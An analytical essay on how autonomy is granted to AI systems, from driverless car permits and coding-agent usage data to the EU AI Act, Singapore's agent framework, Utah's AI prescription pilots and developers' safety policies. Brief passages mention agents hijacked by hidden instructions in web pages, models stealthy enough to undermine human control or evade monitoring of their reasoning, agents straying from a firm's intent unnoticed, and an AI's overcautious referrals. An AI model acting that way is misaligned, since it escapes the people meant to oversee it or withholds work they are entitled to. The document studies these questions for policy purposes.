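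The last permit step may also be the largest, taking a company from a few test cars to a whole city. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023), the city had asked another state regulator to expand driverless services gradually, with safety requirements along the way, but that regulator allowed unlimited expansion. InsideEVs reported that the DMV asked Cruise to halve the number of cars on the road after an earlier incident involving a fire engine.

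### Waymo's safety record

Waymo went through the same permit steps and now has the largest published record of any driverless service. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about three instead of about 58).

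Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury figures for unreported crashes. It counts every crash involving its cars, regardless of fault. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company, used this approach on the first 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can download the data.

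An independent study found a similar result for injuries. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and kept only 22% of the 736 they considered.

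The results for individual cities are less consistent. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the study had little data. In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco is among its best cities, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The two sources count different kinds of crash over different periods, which may explain much of the gap, but a regulator who relied on a national average would not see the gap at all.

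The comparison also includes drunk, tired and distracted human drivers, so it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. The figures don't cover motorways or snow. They combine many versions of the software, so they partly reflect how well Waymo judges when a new version is ready. That may be more useful to a regulator than a record of a single version, because it stays relevant after the next update. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them.

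The company also says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately, but it is collecting miles much faster than Kalra and Paddock assumed. Waymo (2026) had counted just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months. But these are miles with paying passengers, so the evidence about deaths comes only after the increase in autonomy it was supposed to justify.

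RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues for putting self-driving cars into widespread use once they are slightly safer than human drivers. On its account, more people would die if we waited until the cars were nearly perfect, and the extra miles driven would help them become safer sooner. But a slight safety advantage is hard to confirm, because a small difference takes far more miles to detect than a large one.

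Waymo's record is good evidence that a narrow system can move from close supervision to none and end up safer than the average human driver. It is weaker evidence for California's particular steps, because Waymo's results are also good in states without a mileage rule. Driving is also easier to assess than most work, because crashes are easy to count, the car can be compared with human drivers, and it does the same job every day. The retailer would struggle to define a comparable measure of failure for an agent that writes letters.

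### How people come to trust coding agents

Users often raise a general agent's autonomy gradually, without any formal scheme. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it is working.

| Measure | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or experienced users |
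|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (top 0.1%) | Under 25 minutes, autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, under 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, around 10 sessions | About 9%, experienced users |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn is about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew steadily, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic thinks the increase reflects growing trust and more ambitious projects as well as better models. The longest turns then shortened somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more limited tasks.

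Experienced users both approve more and interrupt more, which Anthropic explains as a change in how they supervise. A new user checks each action beforehand and so has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. This explanation is plausible, and the pattern is more reassuring than a decline in both forms of checking would have been.

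The figures can't show that this kind of supervision is safe, because they don't include mistakes that nobody noticed. For example, a new user might interrupt 50 of 1,000 turns and catch 50 of 60 serious mistakes. With experience, the same user might take on harder projects, interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns and catch 90 of 150 serious mistakes. Interruptions would have nearly doubled, but missed mistakes would have risen from 10 to 60. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed.

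People who stay for 750 sessions are also a self-selected group. Someone who lost a week's work to the agent in their tenth session may have stopped using it, and would then not be counted among the experienced users.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000. Claude estimated these figures, and it sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results and usually undo them.

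Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. One of its reasons is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns that this estimate isn't comparable with the length of a turn, and a 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work.

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It measured how much the agent did after each instruction, but didn't update the figures on turn length or automatic approval. The agent took about five actions per instruction for users who seemed new to the subject, compared with 12 for experts. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made about 80% of the decisions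 about how to do it.

Expertise also went with better results. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, experts rescued it almost four times as often as novices. Anthropic compared similar tasks, though experts may still have chosen problems that suited the agent. If the pattern holds elsewhere, how much autonomy an agent can safely have depends partly on who supervises it. The retailer might have to reduce its agent's autonomy when an experienced clerk leaves, even though the agent hasn't changed.

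### Why the middle stages can be risky

When autonomy is raised in steps, there are middle stages in which the system does nearly all the work and a person has to catch its rare mistakes, which people do badly. This makes staging less cautious than it seems, even though each step removes only a little supervision.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about computer-controlled industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the computer and take over when it fails. After about half an hour, even a motivated person can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators who no longer do the job also lose the skills they need in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because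 their operators get so little practice.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. As automation increased, people had less work to do and routine performance improved. But when the automation failed, people who had been relying on more of it coped worse and understood less of what was going on. These problems were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For the retailer, that is the step from an agent that summarises a complaint to one that recommends a refund for the clerk to approve.

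A more accurate agent can leave just as many mistakes if the person checking its work becomes less careful. Suppose a retailer's agent gets 2% of payments wrong and an alert clerk catches 80% of the mistakes, so 40 in every 10,000 payments go out wrong. The retailer then upgrades to an agent with an error rate of only 0.5%. The clerk sees so few mistakes that they stop looking carefully and catch only 10%, so 45 in every 10,000 payments go out wrong, slightly more than before, while the retailer is still paying the clerk.

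In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system did not correctly classify her or predict her path. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety sees the same risk of inattention in ordinary cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises, because supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much.

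Waymo skipped the stage in which customers have to supervise the car. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had dropped a motorway system that needed a watchful driver after filming employees napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones during tests. Waymo still used safety drivers, but they were trained staff whose job was to watch the car.

The findings on coding agents don't fit the simplest version of this account, since experienced users interrupted more often instead of paying less attention. Programmers also have automated tests, which Bainbridge's operators lacked and which can flag a mistake nobody was watching for. Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action, and that what matters is whether they can monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits from fewer approvals, though the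 older research also suggests that constant approval is weak protection. But that research is just as discouraging about monitoring.

The retailer could measure the clerk's attention by occasionally adding an obviously wrong payment, much as airports test security staff by sometimes showing a fake weapon on their X-ray screens. If the clerk misses half of the planted mistakes, then approvals catch about half of the mistakes of that kind. Five months without a correction may then reflect the clerk's inattention, in which case the record doesn't justify giving the agent more autonomy.

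### Whether there is enough time

At 200 payments a day, the retailer needs 150 days to show that its agent makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 payments. Moving through all five of Feng and colleagues' levels takes four promotions, or 600 days if each requires a new clean record of that length. A retailer that started in early December 2026 would finish in late July 2028.

Developers release new models much faster than that. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Even people who follow AI for a living have trouble keeping up. When Zvi published *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, on Thanksgiving, he had not yet assessed what the new OpenAI models could do or covered Gemini Neon properly.

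The retailer could keep one version until the stage is over, but it would miss improvements, and the developer might withdraw the old model before the 150 days were up. A bigger firm with 20,000 payments a day would complete its 30,000 trials in a day and a half. Small firms could pool their records if they used the same model with the same tools and limits, but they would then all be exposed to the same faults.

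The pace may increase further. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecast also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these predictions are right, AI would have overtaken the people supervising the retailer's agent by the time the agent reached its final promotion.

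In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. They soon changed their forecast because of a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors.

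Others expect a longer wait. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Naam argues that OpenAI's own records of real work improved much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply. In a debate on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Even that is sooner than Erdil expected in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI would take another three decades.

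On Erdil's median forecast, the retailer could take an agent through all the levels about eight times before full automation. But it would have to start again whenever it changed the model, so the release schedule limits this kind of staging on any of these forecasts. A payment limit that the agent can't override needs no new record when the model changes, although the retailer would have to check that a more capable agent still couldn't get around it.

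## How laws and company policies stage autonomy

Others besides the retailer have a say in how much its agent does alone. Legislators decide which uses of AI need safeguards, some regulators license particular systems, and the company that made the model has its own policy on what it will release. Some of these laws and policies separate narrow AI from general AI, while others depend only on what the system is for. They also differ in whether they limit autonomy itself or only require precautions, such as testing and record-keeping.

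### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The refund program could therefore fall outside the law if programmers wrote its rules, even though it works unsupervised. If it had learned from past refunds whom to pay, the Act would cover it.

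The Act applies the distinction between narrow and general only to models. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. There is no agreed way to measure generality, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough substitute. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much computing power its training took.

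Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the Future of Life Institute's proposed cap. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and may consider its autonomy and the tools it can use, among other criteria. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties don't limit how long a model may work without a person.

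The Act's strictest rules for systems depend on how they are used. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, marking exams and controlling borders, and treats narrow and general systems alike. A provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a more autonomous system needs more oversight, but in most cases the Act doesn't cap how autonomous a system can be. The clearest exception applies to some of the narrowest systems the Act covers, those that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In general, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

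A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting documents into categories, and doesn't build profiles of people. "Narrow" describes the task, not the system's abilities, so a very capable general model could qualify if its owner gave it a narrow enough task.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation postponed them when it came into force six days earlier. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the delay doesn't cover the transparency duties for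 AI systems that deal directly with people. If the retailer has European customers, its general agent must already be recognisable to them as AI.

### Why agents fit the Act badly

Handling complaints isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so neither of the retailer's systems is high-risk, even if the general agent has access to the whole payment account. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, the use its provider had in mind. Classifying by purpose works for a program that scores borrowers, but less well for an agent sold to do whatever office work its owner requests.

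Suppose a manager tells the general agent to clear a shared inbox that contains twelve job applications. The agent ranks the applicants and sends rejections to the bottom eight. Screening applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, and a firm that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's legal duties. But the manager never chose that purpose, and the agent started screening only because it came across the applications. A lawyer could argue that the retailer should have foreseen this, or that the developer should have excluded hiring in its instructions, and the Act doesn't clearly settle which argument is right.

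Gardhouse and Oueslati, who argue that the Act isn't ready for agents, drew attention to attacks through hidden instructions. These attacks expose a related weakness in the Act. A provider checks a high-risk system against the rules before selling it and again after a substantial modification, but an agent that reads web pages encounters new instructions every day without anyone modifying it.

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts autonomy more directly. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has consented. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The court looked at autonomy in practice, so a bank employee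 who always follows the score doesn't make the decision a human one.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore published a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework covers agents that a company builds or buys, and it doesn't sort them into narrow and general.

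Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026) describes the framework's four parts. A firm should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it, set checkpoints that require a person's approval, test the agent and restrict what it can reach, and help its users act responsibly. JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* says the risk assessment covers which other systems the agent connects to, how sensitive the data is, how autonomous the agent is, and whether one failure could set off others.

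This fits the retailer's problem well. The general agent would score badly on connections and data, so the obvious first remedy is to disconnect it from whatever it doesn't need. The second is a checkpoint for payments over $50. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* notes that the framework is a best-practice guide, so the firm still chooses where its checkpoints go. A cautious firm might put one on every payment, and the clerk who approves them might then stop reading the requests.

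Financial regulators have taken a similar approach. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, released a draft of non-binding guidance for comment, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Reuters reported that the draft warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. It proposed limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set size. It also suggested that firms adapt their personnel procedures to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees".

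A limit on the size of each transaction would have done little at Knight Capital, where the danger came from the total of millions of orders. A bank that follows the FSB's advice should therefore also cap the running total and have software stop trading when the agent reaches the cap. Nobody could have approved those orders one by one, and much of the money would have been gone by the time a person understood the first alarm.

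### Cars and aircraft

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 stages autonomy for a single job, driving. A car counts as driving autonomously if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the car or the road to intervene immediately. To be authorised, it must be able to do this safely and legally. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher bar than the average human driver used in Waymo's published comparison.

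The Act distinguishes features that need a "user-in-charge" from features that don't. A user-in-charge can ignore the road but has to take over within a set time when the car signals. While the car is driving itself, they can't be prosecuted for how it drives. The company behind the authorisation is responsible for that instead, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. If no user-in-charge is needed, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

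Legislators could extend this approach to agents. They would authorise a named function, such as paying refunds, make one company answerable for it, and protect the clerk from blame while the agent was in control. They could also require the agent to be as safe as a careful and competent clerk. That standard would be the hardest part to apply, because nobody keeps national figures on how often clerks pay the wrong refund. The function would also need clear limits, but a general agent's work has few, and an authorisation for refunds would not address the $80 voucher.

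The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority remains with the pilot, air traffic controller or other user. Its 2024 guidance describes six grades, roughly as follows.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the person see or understand a situation | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Suggests or supports a decision | Decides and acts |
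| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks under the person's direction | Directs, monitors and overrides |
| 2B | Works jointly with the person and can take initiative | Shares the decisions and can take over |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone | Can override |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | Cannot override |

A developer has to supply more evidence as the level rises and as the consequences of a failure get worse. An unreliable tool that suggests a radio frequency is a nuisance, while an equally unreliable landing system could kill everyone on board. The guidance covers only levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems that keep learning in flight, so developers have no route to approval for level 3, which in practice caps autonomy. Neither the levels nor the required evidence depends on whether the AI can also do unrelated tasks.

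### Utah's prescription trial

Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals comes closest to the staged scheme that the four premises describe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose refills first because the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Pilots start under supervision and leave it "on evidence, not on schedule". The office is less willing to allow tests whose possible harms are larger and harder to undo.

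Utah allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, includes the company's description of a multi-agent system that interviews the patient, reads a photograph of the pill bottle and checks for drug interactions. Doctronic also runs a chatbot that discusses people's health in general. Utah has in effect confined a fairly general system to a small job, so the limits matter as much as the system's skill. In an early progress report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office said that outside testers had found possible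 weaknesses under deliberate attack, but it thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

The signed agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Utah later tightened the first phase by requiring each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions separately and the office to approve the move to the next phase. The drug list has nine classes, so if those are the groups, the AI needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before all of them can advance, instead of 250.

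The change makes sense because a good record with eye drops is weak evidence about blood thinners. But 250 prescriptions is a small sample. Even if the AI made no dangerous mistakes in that sample, its true rate of such mistakes could be about 1 in 83.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious. They disagreed with 9% of the recommended renewals because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

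A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals and sided with the AI in about two thirds of them. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This way of counting somewhat favors the AI, because the 91% of renewals that the first doctor accepted did not get a second review, and some of them might have failed it.

In Utah's second refill pilot, promotion depends on how often Legion Health's AI agrees with doctors. According to Utah Department of Commerce talking points, it must agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first phase. At Doctronic's 9% disagreement rate, it would have about 22.

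A human doctor might fail this test too. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials say that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Legion's cases should be easier, since it renews only certain psychiatric drugs and has to hand over any patient who shows signs of mania or suicidal thinking. It could also properly raise its agreement rate by referring more of the doubtful cases. But overly deferential reviewers would raise the rate too, and the rate alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

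The American College of Physicians raised a more basic objection in a joint letter to the medical board, arguing that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe to use independently. A refill request may be a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If the AI doesn't ask the question that would reveal this, a doctor who reads only what the AI collected may well approve the renewal, and the missed problem will count as an agreement. To catch such problems, the reviewer would need to speak directly to a sample of patients.

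Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months. By then Utah had removed butalbital and the heart rhythm drug flecainide from the list. Doctronic's agreement ran until October 2026, and the office would have to decide again before extending it.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI would have to show consistent safety in the first phase before it moved to the second. The two sides have since set up a working group. Nolla's acne pilot went to the board before it started, and HealthDay reports that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

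Nolla's AI writes first prescriptions, a bigger step than renewing old ones, yet its first phase covers only 100 patients because acne creams are low risk. The other two pilots announced that month also phase out advance review, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy.

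Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law quoted by TechTarget, worries about "scope creep", in which a company changes its tool after approval with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors thought many of its referrals were overcautious. The change might help patients, and Utah says it isn't rushing to make it. But the adjusted system would handle borderline cases that the old one had passed to a doctor, so the old system's record would be weak evidence of how well the new one handles them.

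### What AI developers promise

The leading developers also have their own policies, most of them built around dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI's own improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, as part of a separate group of risks that don't trigger the same requirements.

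The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to addressing unsupervised action. A model reaches one of its thresholds when Google can't rule out that the model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation to undermine human control. Google proposes automated monitoring of such a model's written reasoning. It had not settled how to handle a more capable model that could evade this monitoring, and described the problem as a matter for research.

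Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be the firmest of the three. It committed the company not to train or release models beyond certain capability thresholds until matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of that commitment with public safety goals and regular risk reports. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but crossing a threshold no longer reliably stops training or release.

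These policies are aimed at catastrophes and leave ordinary failures to the customer. A model that can't help anyone build a weapon passes easily, but it may still send the retailer's customer database to a stranger, so the policies don't determine whether the retailer needs a clerk.

Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to train Claude's character. In the version published in January 2026, the company says it will "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". Meanwhile, it wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without anyone knowing, including the model itself. The constitution treats giving AI irrevocable power over important matters as a much further step that should be avoided for now.

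This approach stages autonomy mainly by trust in a model's aims, with capability as a secondary factor. It fits the result from delegation theory that uncertainty about an agent's bias leads to worse outcomes even if the agent turns out to have none. But it is much vaguer than Utah's scheme. The constitution doesn't say what evidence would count or how much would be enough, and nobody outside the company has to agree to an increase in autonomy. Anthropic also earns more when customers let Claude do more, which is a reason to want the tests in writing.

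### Bills and a proposed compact

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for what their models do unintentionally.

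That liability rule could affect autonomy more than the power to block releases, because a regulator that approves a model approves it for every use, not only for handling refunds. A developer that has to pay when an agent wrongly deletes a stranger's files has a reason to care how much its customers let the agent do, and might require human approvals in its contracts.

Britain is pursuing an international agreement first. In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to seek it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Negotiators will have to decide whether "control" means, for example,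 that a clerk approves each payment or that a minister can order a shutdown.

### Where the limits on autonomy are

| Scheme | Uses the narrow–general line? | What makes the rules stricter | Limits autonomy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | For models only | Capability and computing power for models, use for systems | Rarely |
| Singapore's framework | No | Access, data, autonomy, knock-on failures | Yes, but voluntary |
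| FSB draft | No | Risk of the action, such as its size | Yes, but voluntary |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | No, covers one job | Whether a person must be ready to take over | Yes |
| EASA levels | No, covers one industry | Authority left to the person, severity of failure | Yes |
| Utah pilots | Chooses narrow tasks | Possible harm, reversibility, the record so far | Yes |
| Developers' safety policies | Aimed at general models | Dangerous capabilities | Mostly no |
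| Anthropic's constitution | No | Lack of trust in the model's values | Yes, without set thresholds |
| US bills | Aimed at the most advanced models | Capability | They could block a model altogether |

Regulators mostly set binding limits on autonomy when they are dealing with a single job, as California does with its driverless permits. A regulator who knows the job can define failure, count how often it happens and name the person who should take over. Rules for general models mostly cover what the developer must test, report and protect, because no official can list everything the model will do. Developers of general models therefore have more paperwork, but the rules seldom limit what a customer's agent may do alone.

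None of the schemes gives a system more autonomy simply because it has become more capable. Utah asks for a track record on the task, EASA for evidence that suits the level, and Anthropic for reasons to trust the model's values. The European exceptions, the two-person check and the right to a human decision, limit the autonomy even of systems that may be excellent at their tasks.

The retailer's general agent falls into a gap between the two kinds of rule. Its model may be subject to European duties on systemic risk and to its developer's tests for weapons and cyberattacks. But refunds aren't a high-risk use, no regulator licenses them, and the guidance on agents is voluntary. The manager could probably remove the clerk and let the agent decide whom to pay without breaking any of these rules.
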